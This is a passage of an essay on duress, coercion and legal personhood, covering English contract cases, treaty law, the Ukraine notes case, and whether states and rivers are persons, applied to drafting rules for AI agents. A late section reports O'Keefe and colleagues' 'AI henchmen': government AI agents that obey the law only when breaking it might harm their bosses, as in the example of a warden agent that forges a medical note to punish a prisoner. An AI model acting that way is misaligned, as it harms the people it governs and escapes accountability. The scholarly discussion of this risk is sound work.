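A contract made under duress is voidable, meaning that it stands until the victim chooses to cancel it.

*Universe Tankships* (decided in 1982, reported in 1983) shows how much depends on the first element. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of trade unions, campaigned against ships that sailed under foreign flags with low-paid crews. When the *Universe Sentinel* docked at Milford Haven in Wales, the Federation got tug crews to refuse to help it leave. The owners were losing so much money that they paid $80,000, mostly in back pay for the crew. They later sued to recover $6,480 of it, which had gone into the Federation's welfare fund.

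The Federation conceded that the owners had had no practical choice, so the House of Lords had to decide only whether the pressure was legitimate. Parliament had protected industrial action over terms of employment, but the judges held by three votes to two that this protection did not extend to the demand for the welfare fund. The owners got the $6,480 back, although the same boycott was legitimate pressure for the rest of the money. Lord Scarman, who dissented on the result, rejected the idea that a victim of duress has no will. He said that the victim typically submits on purpose because it realizes it has no other practical choice.

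*Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989) is a simpler case. Kafco, a small importer of basketware, had won an order from the retail chain Woolworths. Atlas, a national carrier, agreed to deliver the goods for £1.10 a carton. Its manager had expected loads of at least 400 cartons, but the first had only about 200. Atlas then sent a driver with an empty trailer and a new agreement setting a minimum of £440 a load. The driver was to leave without the goods if Kafco did not sign. Christmas was close, Kafco could not find another carrier in time, and it would have lost the Woolworths order. It signed under protest and later refused to pay the higher charge. The judge held that Kafco did not have to pay it.

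Both companies had made a bad bargain or might have been about to make one. But Kafco had a contractual right to deliveries at £1.10, so Atlas was threatening to leave it worse off than it would be if the contract were honoured.

### Threats to do something lawful

Blackmail is a problem for the baseline account. A blackmailer usually threatens to do something he is free to do, such as report a real crime. If the victim has no right to the blackmailer's silence, the blackmailer seems to be offering to sell it. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes Lord Atkin's 1937 explanation that in many such cases what a person has to justify "is not the threat, but the demand".

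In *Pakistan International Airline Corp v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered how far this reasoning applies to business. Times Travel, a small travel agent in Birmingham, sold almost nothing but tickets for flights to and from Pakistan. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), the airline was the only operator of those flights and could end the agency contract at a month's notice. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In 2012 the airline gave notice, cut the number of tickets Times Travel could sell, and offered a new contract if the agent gave up its claims for past commission. Times Travel accepted because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

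The agent lost, although the judges agreed that a threat to do something lawful can be duress. Fountain Court Chambers' *Supreme Court reaffirms existence of lawful act duress in English law* (2021) reports that they declined to follow suggestions from abroad that only unlawful acts should count. But Lord Hodge, for the majority, kept the doctrine very narrow. Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress* identifies only two situations in which the judgment recognizes it. In one, somebody exploits knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative of the victim. In the other, somebody who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable and then demands that the claimant drop the claim.

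Lord Burrows would have gone a little further. He thought that pressure of the second kind could be illegitimate if the party applying it had deliberately made the claimant more vulnerable and did not genuinely believe it had a defence to the claim. The airline did believe it had a defence, so he also ruled against Times Travel.

The baseline account gives the same answer. Times Travel had no right to a new contract, so the airline would not have left it worse off than it was entitled to be by refusing one. Some readers will see this as a flaw in the account, since Times Travel was as helpless as Kafco. The majority was more worried that if great bargaining power were enough for duress, many contracts between a large firm and a small one would be open to challenge.

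### The bakery's flour

Suppose the chain has bought the mill that supplies the bakery and put its agent in charge of sales. In mid-December the bakery has enough flour for three days, and no other mill can deliver for ten days. Closing for a week would cost the bakery £20,000. After the agent's email arrives, the bakery's board votes to give in.

| What the agent threatens and demands | Likely result in English law |
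|---|---|
| To break a contract to deliver until March unless the bakery pays £6,000 extra | Duress, as in *Atlas Express* |
| To stop deliveries that no contract requires unless the bakery pays £6,000 extra | Hard bargaining |
| To stop deliveries that no contract requires unless the bakery drops a claim over spoiled flour, which the mill honestly disputes | Not duress, as in *Times Travel* |
| The same, but the agent knows the claim is good and lied about delivery dates so that the bakery would run short | Probably duress |

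The bakery's position is nearly the same in every row, as it will run out of flour by the weekend unless it gives in. The contract separates the first row from the second. Asking whether the agent overbore anyone's will does not separate them, because paying £6,000 to avoid losing £20,000 is rational. If the bakery had a month's flour in its storeroom, the agent's threat in the first row would be just as wrongful, but the bakery would have a reasonable alternative and probably could not plead duress.

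The second row could also change if the mill dominated its market, because competition law sometimes forbids a dominant firm from refusing to supply a customer. If the law forbade the refusal here, the agent would be threatening an unlawful act.

If a chain's agent tells an independent mill to stop supplying a bakery or lose the chain's orders, the agent is pressuring the mill. This may harm the bakery, but it doesn't coerce the bakery, because the agent demands nothing from it.

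### Treaties signed under pressure

The law of treaties distinguishes between threatening a state's representative and threatening the state. Under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it by personally threatening the state's representative. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of international law in the United Nations Charter.

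In March 1939 Germany used both kinds of pressure on Czechoslovakia. Emil Hácha, the country's elderly president, went to Berlin, where Hitler and his ministers kept him up until early morning and threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, a doctor revived him, and he signed his country over to German protection. Article 51 covers the treatment of Hácha himself, and Article 52 covers the threat to bomb Prague.

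Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses a moral baseline. It voids treaties obtained by force only if the force violated the UN Charter, because an aggressor has no right to be free from lawful force. If every treaty signed under military pressure were void, a treaty that made an aggressor withdraw would be void too. The drafters kept such treaties valid by limiting the article this way and by adding a separate article on aggressor states.

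At the Vienna conference on the law of treaties, nineteen states from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe proposed that the rule voiding treaties obtained by force should count economic and political pressure as force. Many of these states had recently become independent, and their supporters argued that a rich country could ruin a poor one's economy without sending soldiers. Western governments replied that the idea was too vague, because states of unequal wealth bargain all the time and a government could use such a clause to escape any treaty it regretted. The nineteen states did not press their amendment to a vote. In exchange, the conference adopted a declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. The declaration did not void treaties obtained by economic pressure.

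The International Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about intervention. The court held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United States had done this to Nicaragua by arming and training the contra rebels. It had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a complete trade embargo. The court did not regard these economic measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, but it held that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Like Kafco, Nicaragua had a right to trade because the other side had promised it.

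### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has since defined economic coercion for itself. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the European Commission's definition covers a foreign country that uses trade or investment measures, or the threat of them, to interfere with "legitimate sovereign choices" that belong to the Union or one of its member states. The aim must be to make the Union or the member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Regulation 2023/2675, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU respond with measures such as tariffs and limits on access to public contracts.

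GMF's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* identifies the instrument's immediate cause as China's informal retaliation against Lithuania in 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius. China put pressure on the Lithuanian state through companies. Lithuanian goods got stuck at Chinese customs, and so did some goods from other EU countries that contained Lithuanian parts.

Unlike Article 52 and English duress, this definition depends on the purpose of the pressure, and a trade measure can qualify even if no treaty forbids it. The result then depends on which choices are "legitimate". The EU itself makes some trade privileges conditional on human rights, and a government that loses them might well call that coercion. Under the regulation, officials must consider whether the foreign country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognized concern, which partly addresses this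 problem.

The EU had never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument as of early February 2026, according to Houthoff's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* (2026). Sidley's *The EU's "Trade Bazooka"* (2026) reported the same in January. The obvious occasion to use it that winter was President Trump's threat to put an additional 10 percent tariff on goods from eight European countries in a dispute over Greenland. He later withdrew the threat.

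The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (November 2026) attributes the EU's difficulty in responding to coercion to its procedure. A majority of member states in the Council must agree before the EU can declare that coercion is taking place, so political hesitation stops the process before anyone discusses a response. The paper proposes that the Commission make that finding and the member states decide the response. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, likewise think the real constraint is political. The Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026) describes a rapid-response measure that France and Germany proposed in October.

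The delay also matters for the definition of coercion. Whether a country has been coerced should depend on what another country did to it, but in the EU the official answer also depends on whether governments are ready to confront the other country.

### Ukraine's $3 billion notes

One case applies the private law of duress to a state. In 2013 Ukraine was preparing to sign an association agreement with the European Union, which Russia opposed. That August, Russian customs held up Ukrainian goods at the border. In September Sergei Glazyev, an adviser to President Putin, warned publicly that Russia might no longer guarantee Ukraine's statehood if it signed. In November the government of President Viktor Yanukovych suspended preparations to sign, and in December Ukraine borrowed $3 billion from Russia. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barristers represented Ukraine, describes the loan as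 part of a $15 billion programme.

The loan took the form of notes, a kind of tradable bond, that paid 5 percent interest a year and fell due in December 2015. An English company, the Law Debenture Trust Corporation, acted as trustee for the holder of the notes, which was always Russia. The parties had chosen English law and English courts.

Yanukovych lost power in February 2014, and Russia annexed Crimea soon afterwards. Ukraine still made three interest payments, totalling $223,333,350 according to the Court of Appeal's 2018 judgment in *Ukraine v Law Debenture Trust Corp*. It then refused to repay the principal. In 2016 the trustee sued on Russia's instructions and asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial because the defence has no real prospect of success. The judge granted it, but the Court of Appeal reversed him because it thought Ukraine had an arguable defence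 of duress.

The case then went to the UK Supreme Court, which heard it in 2019 and 2021 and ruled in March 2023. The court's *Press Summary of The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023) sets out four defences.

In its first two defences, Ukraine argued that under its own constitution and statutes it had no capacity to issue the notes and its finance minister had no authority to sign them. All five judges rejected both defences. In English law, a state that the British government recognizes is a legal person with full capacity, and its domestic law cannot reduce that capacity. The minister had apparent authority because the whole Ukrainian government had behaved as though he could sign.

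The third defence was duress, and here the majority of four separated two kinds of pressure:

- **Trade restrictions.** Sanctions, embargoes and protectionism are normal aspects of statecraft, so English law does not treat them as illegitimate in themselves. Whether Russia's measures broke international law made no difference.
- **Threats of force.** An attack on Ukraine would almost inevitably involve violence against its soldiers and civilians, and would probably destroy property. Threatening one could therefore be duress of the person or duress of goods, two old and well-established kinds of illegitimate pressure.

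Ukraine could therefore defend the claim at a trial, but only by relying on the alleged threats of force. If it proves them, the trustee will have to show that they did not contribute to Ukraine's decision to borrow, much as in *Barton*. The trade restrictions may still help Ukraine indirectly, if they made the threats of force more effective.

Ukraine's fourth defence was that it could refuse payment as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law allows a state to take to make another state stop wronging it. The majority held that English contract law has no such defence and that English courts should not settle disputes of this kind between states.

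Lord Carnwath dissented on the last two defences. He thought it artificial to separate the economic threats from the military ones, since they were parts of one course of action. He also thought the rules governing how states treat each other were relevant to whether one state's pressure on another was legitimate.

His second point is strong. The majority's remark about normal statecraft relies on a baseline like the one Nozick found inadequate for the slave. States often restrict trade, but Ukraine may still have had a right to better treatment. If Russia had promised by treaty to let Ukrainian goods in, it was threatening to take away something Ukraine was entitled to, just as Atlas was with Kafco. The majority's best answer is that English judges would have to interpret treaties that Parliament never made part of English law, and decide which of two governments had broken them.

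Mitchell, in *No Ordinary English Contract Dispute*, expects lawyers to remember the case for establishing that a state can in principle rely on duress of the person or of goods when someone threatens its population or territory. But the majority based this on the harm an attack would do to people and property. Ukraine had also complained of threats to its independence, and the ruling gives those no separate weight. A state facing a credible threat of annexation without bloodshed or destruction would have a harder case, even though it might lose everything that makes it a state.

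UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that the dispute was to go to trial in the High Court on the narrower defence. No trial or settlement appears to have followed. Even if Ukraine won, it might still have to repay the $3 billion it received, because a party that cancels a contract for duress normally has to return what it was given. Ukraine would then have to argue that Russia's later conduct changes this, or accept avoiding only the interest.

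### One definition, several baselines

Wertheimer's two tests can apply to human beings, firms and states, with the added condition that the target gives in because of the threat. Neither the tests nor this condition requires the target to feel anything. However, the three kinds of target have different rights. A human being has a right not to suffer violence. A firm has rights to its property and to what others have promised it by contract, but not to its customers. A state has a right not to face unlawful force, but its right to be free from economic pressure has been in dispute since at least 1969. People who agree on the definition of coercion can therefore still disagree about whether an embargo is coercive.

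The definition also needs adjusting for threats of violence. *Barton* did not require the managing director to show that he had no other way out, and a rule for an AI agent should not require this either. A developer might also forbid the agent from frightening a human being into a rushed decision, even if the threatened act is lawful, because panic can spoil a person's judgment in a way that has no clear equivalent in a board vote.

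The rewritten list of protected interests forbade the agent to "use an unlawful threat to get anyone to act, including anyone acting for an organization". This covers the threatened breach of contract only if the agent understands that "unlawful" includes more than crimes, and it misses threats to do something lawful. As with deception, it is easier to regulate what the agent says than what the target can do about it, since the agent can't see how much flour is in the storeroom. The developer could write:

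> Do not threaten violence, damage to property, a breach of contract or any other unlawful act to make a person, an organization or a government do something. Do not demand payment for keeping a secret or withholding a report. Do not use any threat, even a lawful one, to make someone drop a claim you believe is valid.

Under this rule, the café may still threaten to buy its bread elsewhere. The agent may threaten to sue over an unpaid bill and may charge any price for flour that isn't under contract.

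The rule is harder to apply to governments, even assuming it protects them. Suppose a trade ministry asks an agent to draft a letter threatening a neighbouring state with tariffs that a treaty forbids. On the majority's approach in the Ukraine case, the treaty would not make the threat illegitimate, but on Lord Carnwath's it would count against the ministry. The developer has to choose between these approaches by stating whether "unlawful" includes breaches of international law.

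## Whether states, governments and regimes are protected

If a trade ministry threatens tariffs, those tariffs could hurt a country, the ministers who run it or the political system that put them in office. People use the word "government" for any of these, so a rule against harming governments is unclear unless its author says which one it protects.

### State, regime and government

A state is a lasting legal body, such as France or Costa Rica. Lawyers usually define it by Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933). Under that article, a state "as a person of international law" should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only sixteen countries, all in the Americas, had ratified the treaty by 2016, but lawyers elsewhere use the same criteria. Under Article 3, a state's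 political existence does not depend on recognition by other states.

The government is the group of people who hold office at a particular time. The regime is the set of rules by which people gain and use power, such as parliamentary democracy or military rule. (Journalists often call any government they dislike a "regime", which is a different usage.)

| Event | Government | Regime | State |
|---|---|---|---|
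| The ruling party loses an election | Loses office | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The army removes the president and ends elections | Loses office | Replaced | Continues, with its debts and treaties |
| A neighbour annexes the country | Loses office or flees | Usually replaced | Loses control of its territory and may cease to exist |
| A hacker empties the treasury | Has less to spend | Unchanged | Loses property |

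An election defeat harms the government in the wider of Joel Feinberg's two senses, because it sets back the ministers' interests by taking away their salaries and the power to carry out their plans. It does not wrong them, since they had no right to stay in office without the voters' support. The defeat does not harm the state even in the wider sense, because the state keeps its territory, property and treaties, and a change of ministers is a normal part of democracy.

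An AI agent that writes leaflets for an opposition party is trying to harm the government, in the wider sense of harm, without harming the state. A rule that forbids harm to "governments" without defining harm would stop the agent from writing the leaflets.

### Tinoco's debts

In January 1917 Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González. He then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and introduced a new constitution. He left for Europe in August 1919, and his government soon fell. The restored Congress passed a law cancelling his government's contracts and some of its banknotes. The law left the Royal Bank of Canada with 998,000 colones in worthless notes and ended a British-owned company's oil concession. Britain took up both claims, and the two countries asked William Howard Taft, the U.S. chief justice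 and a former president, to arbitrate.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government could not bind the country because it had violated the constitution of 1871. Taft's award, reprinted in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), rejected this. Since every revolution breaks the old constitution, Costa Rica's argument would mean that no revolution could produce a government. Taft instead considered who had actually governed. For two years under Tinoco, the courts had sat, Congress had passed laws and nobody else had claimed to rule the country.

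Costa Rica also pointed out that Britain had never recognized Tinoco's government. Twenty governments had recognized it, but the United States refused because Tinoco took power illegally, and its wartime allies also refused. Taft replied that a refusal based on how a ruler came to power is weak evidence about whether he controls the country. In principle, the state was still bound by what Tinoco's government had done in its name.

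Britain nevertheless lost both claims. The case digest in Probe International's *Great Britain v. Costa Rica* (1988) describes the banking transactions as "full of irregularities". The bank knew the money was for Tinoco's own use abroad, not for public business. The oil concession failed because only one chamber of Tinoco's legislature had approved it, and his own constitution required both.

An agent could follow Taft's distinction between a state and its ruler. Stealing from the treasury under a dictator is stealing from the country, but refusing to fund the dictator's retirement takes nothing from it.

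### Why "person" usually leaves out the state

American courts presume that "person" in a statute includes companies but not the sovereign, meaning the federal government and the fifty states. *Wilson v. Omaha Indian Tribe* held that "white person" included corporations but not the state of Iowa.

The most important modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989). Ray Will alleged that the department denied him a promotion to data systems analyst because his brother had been a student activist and the subject of a police "red squad" file. He sued under Section 1983, an 1871 civil-rights statute that makes "every person" who violates someone's constitutional rights under state authority liable to the victim. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a state is not a person under this statute. Justice White thought "every person" would be an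 awkward way to refer to a state, and that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to override the states' traditional immunity from lawsuits.

The Court treats cities differently from states. In *Monell v. New York City Department of Social Services* (1978), it had held that a city is a person under the same statute. White explained that the Eleventh Amendment, which restricts suits against states in federal court, does not protect cities, and that cities no longer had the states' immunity when Congress passed the law. A state official sued in his official capacity is a person if the claimant asks for an order that he stop doing something, but not if the claimant asks for damages.

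Justice Brennan's dissent traced the presumption to an old English principle that an Act of Parliament does not bind the king unless it names him. Brennan objected that the principle protects only the government that made the law, whereas Congress was legislating for the states. He added that statutes meant to prevent injury and wrong bound even the king, and said he could hardly imagine a better example of such a statute than Section 1983.

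Brennan lost that argument, and the U.S. Supreme Court later extended the presumption. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former employee alleged that a state agency had overstated its staff's hours to get more federal money. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue "any person" who defrauds the federal government in this way. Justice Scalia held that the state was not a person under the Act, and noted that the presumption for corporations is "just the opposite". Three years later, in *Cook County v. United States ex rel. Chandler*, the Court held that private individuals can sue local governments under the Act.

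These cases concern who can be sued. *Return Mail v. U.S. Postal Service* (2019) comes closer to the question of who is protected. A company accused the Postal Service of using its patented method for handling undeliverable mail. The Postal Service wanted to challenge the patent through a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. It argued that the presumption that "person" excludes the government should be weak when being a person would help the government. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. Justice Sotomayor observed that federal agencies face lower and more predictable risks in patent disputes than private companies do, so Congress could reasonably have treated them differently.

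Governments have sometimes counted as persons when they were the victims. In *Georgia v. Evans* (1942), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia was a "person" that could sue an alleged asphalt cartel, because otherwise the state would have had no remedy. In *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), it let foreign governments sue drug companies for allegedly fixing the price of antibiotics. But in 1941 it had refused to let the federal government claim damages under the same antitrust law, and Congress did not allow such claims until 1955.

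If the bread chain's agent applied the presumption to its own rule, the rule would forbid it to lie to a city's food inspectors but allow it to lie to a state's tax office. No developer would choose that result. The presumption developed mainly to decide when someone may sue the government, so it is a poor guide to whom an agent may cheat. A developer who wants the rule to protect public bodies should name them in it.

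### Foreign states and due process

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution provides that no "person" shall lose life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under this clause, courts generally require "minimum contacts", meaning a sufficient connection between the defendant and the place where the claimant sues, so a defendant benefits from counting as a person.

Two Americans, Michael Price and Roger Frey, sued Libya for torture and hostage-taking after spending months in prison there. In the D.C. Circuit's *Price v. Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2002), a federal appeals court held that Libya is not a person under the clause. The Supreme Court had already said that American states are not, and the judges saw no reason to treat Libya better. Foreign states can also defend their interests through diplomacy. (Libya still had some success, because the court found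 the allegations insufficient as the two men had first stated them.)

A state-owned company may have more protection than the state. Liberia's National Port Authority presented itself as an independent corporation, and the D.C. Circuit (2012) accepted that it was a person. A foreign contractor that had won an arbitration award against the Authority could not enforce it in Washington, because the Authority had too little connection with the United States. Liberia itself could not have used that defence. White & Case's *US Supreme Court Holds FSIA Does Not Require Proof of Minimum Contacts* reports that several courts distinguish between states and their agencies in this way.

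Wuerth, in *Due Process Rights of Foreign Nations*, argues that these courts are wrong and that foreign states are persons entitled to the same process as other defendants. A brief summarized in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Foreign States are "Persons"* suggests that judges deny that foreign states are persons because they worry about how much process those states might demand, which is a separate question. The objection is fair, and it also applies to rules for AI agents, since a developer can protect a state from theft without protecting it from criticism.

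The Supreme Court did not settle the matter in *CC/Devas v. Antrix* (June 2025). Devas, a satellite company, had won $562.5 million in arbitration against Antrix, a company owned by the Indian government, and wanted an American court to enforce the award. The justices held unanimously that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the statute on suing foreign states, does not itself require minimum contacts. Gibson Dunn, which represented Devas's owners, notes in *Supreme Court Rejects Additional Minimum Contacts Requirement for Personal Jurisdiction* that the Court left open whether the Constitution requires them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act's Requirements for Personal Jurisdiction over Foreign States*, the Court has never decided whether foreign states or their agencies are persons under the Due Process Clause.

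Two weeks later, *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* raised a similar issue about bodies that the United States does not recognize as states. The family of Ari Fuld, an American killed in the West Bank in 2018, sued the Organization and the Palestinian Authority. Lower courts had treated both as persons because neither was a recognized state, which gave them a defence that Libya lacked. Under a 2019 law, the two bodies accept the jurisdiction of American courts if they make certain payments connected with attacks on Americans. The Supreme Court upheld this law, reasoning that the Fifth Amendment limits federal courts less tightly than the Fourteenth limits state courts. It did not need to decide whether the two bodies were persons.

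### Whether a state has moral claims of its own

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the classic defence of states as persons in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He described a nation as a moral person with its own understanding and will, able to have duties and rights. He inferred that nations, like human beings, are equal by nature. He wrote that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and that a small republic is as sovereign as a powerful kingdom. The Montevideo Convention's articles on equality and non-intervention belong to this tradition.

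The political scientist Alexander Wendt defended a modern version in "The State as Person in International Theory" (2004). He argued that states really are intentional agents, because their behaviour follows patterns that persist as officials come and go. He was less sure whether a state is also a kind of organism or has anything like consciousness. Scholars of international relations constantly attribute beliefs and aims to states, but many regard this as a useful fiction.

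David Luban's "Just War and Human Rights" (1980) disputed the moral importance of sovereignty. International law gives sovereignty to any government in control of its territory, however it treats the population. Luban thought that a state has a moral claim to be left alone only if the people it rules have in some sense consented to it, and that their human rights matter more than its borders. Wendt's claim that a state is an agent, even if true, does not refute this, because a criminal gang can also be an agent.

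Luban was criticizing Michael Walzer, who replied the same year. Walzer agreed that a state's rights come from its people. But he thought foreigners should normally presume that a government fits its community, because they know little about it and because a people has a right to work out its own politics. In his view, massacre and enslavement defeat this presumption, but ordinary repression does not. Luban answered that a tyranny may fit its people only in the sense that it holds them down by force.

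Luban explains better why states matter, but Walzer's caution is useful for someone writing rules, because an AI agent knows even less about a distant country than a foreign minister does, and a user can mislead it.

### A democracy, a dictatorship and a government in exile

Suppose an agent breaks into a democracy's tax system and corrects errors in the taxpayers' favour. Vattel would object that the agent interfered with a sovereign nation. By Luban's reasoning, the intrusion is also wrong, because the citizens chose institutions, not the agent, to run their taxes. The two views give the same answer in most cases involving democracies.

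Vattel's approach and Luban's view differ more over a dictatorship. When an agent helps people get round a censor to read accurate news, Vattel's approach counts this as interference if a foreign state is behind it, while on Luban's view the censor has no claim to object. Luban's view still limits what the agent may do to the dictatorship, because the people's claims protect much of the state that oppresses them. Cutting off the electricity would hurt hospital patients, and stealing public money might leave teachers unpaid.

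If one man makes every decision in a state, Wendt's argument gives little reason to treat the state as an agent separate from him, as with the bakery whose owner never consults her directors. But few dictators rule so completely, because they depend on ministries, armies and parties with their own procedures.

A government in exile has officials but little or no territory. Norway's government fled to London in 1940 and continued to direct the country's large merchant fleet while Germany occupied Norway. It governed almost nothing at home by Taft's test of control. But international law does not let a military occupier acquire sovereignty just by holding territory, and Britain still treated the exiles as Norway's government. Vattel's theory explains why Norway still had claims, but not who could make them on its behalf. Luban's theory gives that role to whoever the Norwegians accepted, and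 parliament had given the government wide powers before it left the country.

Afghanistan is a harder case because the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 while some diplomats of the fallen republic kept their posts abroad. Families of people killed on September 11, 2001, had won judgments against the Taliban and tried to collect them from the Afghan central bank's money in New York. In 2023 a federal judge refused, partly because the money belonged to Afghanistan and not to the Taliban. An agent could likewise distinguish a country from the regime that controls it. If two officials each claim to speak for one country and ask for its money, the agent should pay neither until a court or another competent authority has decided between them.

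### Three possible rules for an AI agent

A developer could protect all governments, only legitimate ones, or citizens and the public institutions they depend on. The table is based on the wider sense of "harm".

| What a user asks the agent to do | Protect all governments | Protect legitimate governments | Protect citizens and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write leaflets for the opposition in a democracy | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
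| Help people in a dictatorship read banned news | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shut down a dictatorship's power grid | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Plan a coup against an elected government | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Protecting all governments is the easiest rule to apply, because the agent only has to find out who is in control. A narrower definition of harm would also let the agent write the leaflets. But the rule would still favour whoever holds power, and it would forbid deceiving the secret police to hide a refugee.

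Protecting only legitimate governments fits Luban's argument better, but it requires the agent to judge legitimacy. Foreign governments disagreed about Tinoco even though they had diplomats in the country. After a close election, thousands of users might tell an agent that the winner had cheated. If it believed them, the whole government would lose protection at once, including its hospitals and water supply. A mistake would be most likely during a crisis, when it would also do the most damage.

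The third rule avoids most of these problems because protection for a power station does not depend on who is president. Its weakness is the word "institutions", which could include a censor's office or a torture centre. The developer could write:

> Do not sabotage, break into or steal from the public services, courts, election bodies or treasury of any country, whoever governs it. Do not use lies or unlawful threats to change a public body's decision, except to protect someone from persecution. Do not help anyone take or keep power by force or fraud. Criticizing a government, protesting peacefully against it or campaigning to defeat it in an election is not harm.

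The exception for persecution brings back some judgment about the regime, but a mistake there affects only one lie rather than a whole country's safety. The ban on taking power by force would also rule out helping a justified revolution. A developer could reasonably accept this drawback because people planning a coup usually describe it as a liberation.

### AI agents that work for a government

Sometimes the government is the user, and the people who need protection are those it governs. Tinoco needed soldiers to seize power. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that any would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and officials who violate people's rights risk prosecution or a lawsuit. If AI agents that cared only about their bosses' interests replaced these people, the safeguard of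 their possible refusal would largely disappear. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their bosses into trouble.

In their best example, a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight is rude to a guard. To punish him, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden under Section 1983, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute. *Will* bars a Section 1983 claim against the state, which in the example is also immune under its own law. The medical staff believed the forged note, so they are not liable either. The prisoner might still try to sue the officials who installed or supervised the agent, but he would have to show that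 they themselves had violated his rights.

O'Keefe and his co-authors conclude that the law should bar AI agents from some government jobs unless their developers can show that the agents reliably obey the law. They do not rule out banning AI agents from government entirely, but they doubt that this would be wise. Agents could improve public services, and regulators may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones.

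More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report disagreement over whether liability would be enough to control private companies' AI agents. Few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. Participants also objected that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and that an agent that never overlooks a breach could make rarely used laws oppressive. This criticism applies especially to governments.

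A greater difficulty is that governments make the laws, so an agent that obeys every statute will help a dictatorship that has legalized persecution. The agent therefore needs some limits that no legislature can remove, such as a ban on killing or torturing human beings. The developer has to choose these limits, which brings back part of the problem of legitimacy that relying on law was supposed to avoid.

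A coup makes it uncertain which law an agent should follow. In January 1917 an agent working for Costa Rica's treasury should have followed the constitution of 1871 and refused Tinoco's orders. By 1918, on Taft's reasoning, Tinoco headed the actual government, and an agent that still refused every order would have stopped paying teachers and hospitals. The agent could keep making routine payments throughout, but refuse to carry out arrests, transfer reserves or change election rules until a court or legislature outside the new ruler's control had confirmed his authority. Under a lasting dictatorship that confirmation might never come, and the agent would keep refusing those orders.

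## Rivers, ecosystems and religious idols as legal persons

Some legal systems make a river, a lagoon or a religious statue a legal person, which doesn't require anyone to believe that it can think. Unlike a state, it has no officials to act for it, so the law gives certain people the power to sue in its name, manage its property and spend any damages on it.

### Stone's polluted stream

The best-known argument for treating nature as a legal person is Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972). Stone considered a factory that pollutes a stream. Under ordinary law, only someone with rights of his own, such as a farmer downstream, could sue. The farmer might not bother, or might accept a small payment not to sue. If he did sue, the court would count his losses but not the dead fish, and he would not have to spend the damages on restoring the stream.

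Stone proposed that a guardian sue in the stream's name, that the court count the damage to the stream itself, and that the money go into a fund for restoring it. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Price (2021) compares these guardians to those who act for children and incapacitated adults. According to the USC Gould School of Law, where Stone taught, Stone also argued that the environment merited the same recognition as corporations and ships, because the law already gave them rights.

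An obvious objection is that nobody knows what a stream wants. Stone answered that he could tell from yellowing grass when his lawn needed water, and that this was easier than telling whether "the United States" wanted to appeal against a judgment. His answer works less well for a wild forest than for a lawn, because everyone agrees what a lawn is for. A forest fire kills old trees but makes room for seedlings, and the guardian has to decide whether that is good for the forest.

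Stone hurried the article into print because the U.S. Supreme Court was about to decide a case that suited its argument. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, had sued in 1969 to stop Walt Disney's company from building a ski resort in California's Mineral King Valley. The Court ruled 4–3 that the club could not sue because it had not claimed that the resort would affect its members. As the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor records, Justice Douglas dissented, citing Stone and arguing that the valley should be able to sue for its own preservation.

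### Why idols own property in India

By then, Indian courts had been using a similar device for decades. Hindus had for centuries given land and money to the deities of particular temples, and judges under British rule had to decide who owned these gifts. In a Bombay case of 1888, the men who ran a temple claimed the offerings as their own. The court replied that they could not treat the idol as a god when they invited gifts and as a block of stone when they kept the gifts. Making the idol the owner protected the gifts from the temple's managers as well as from thieves.

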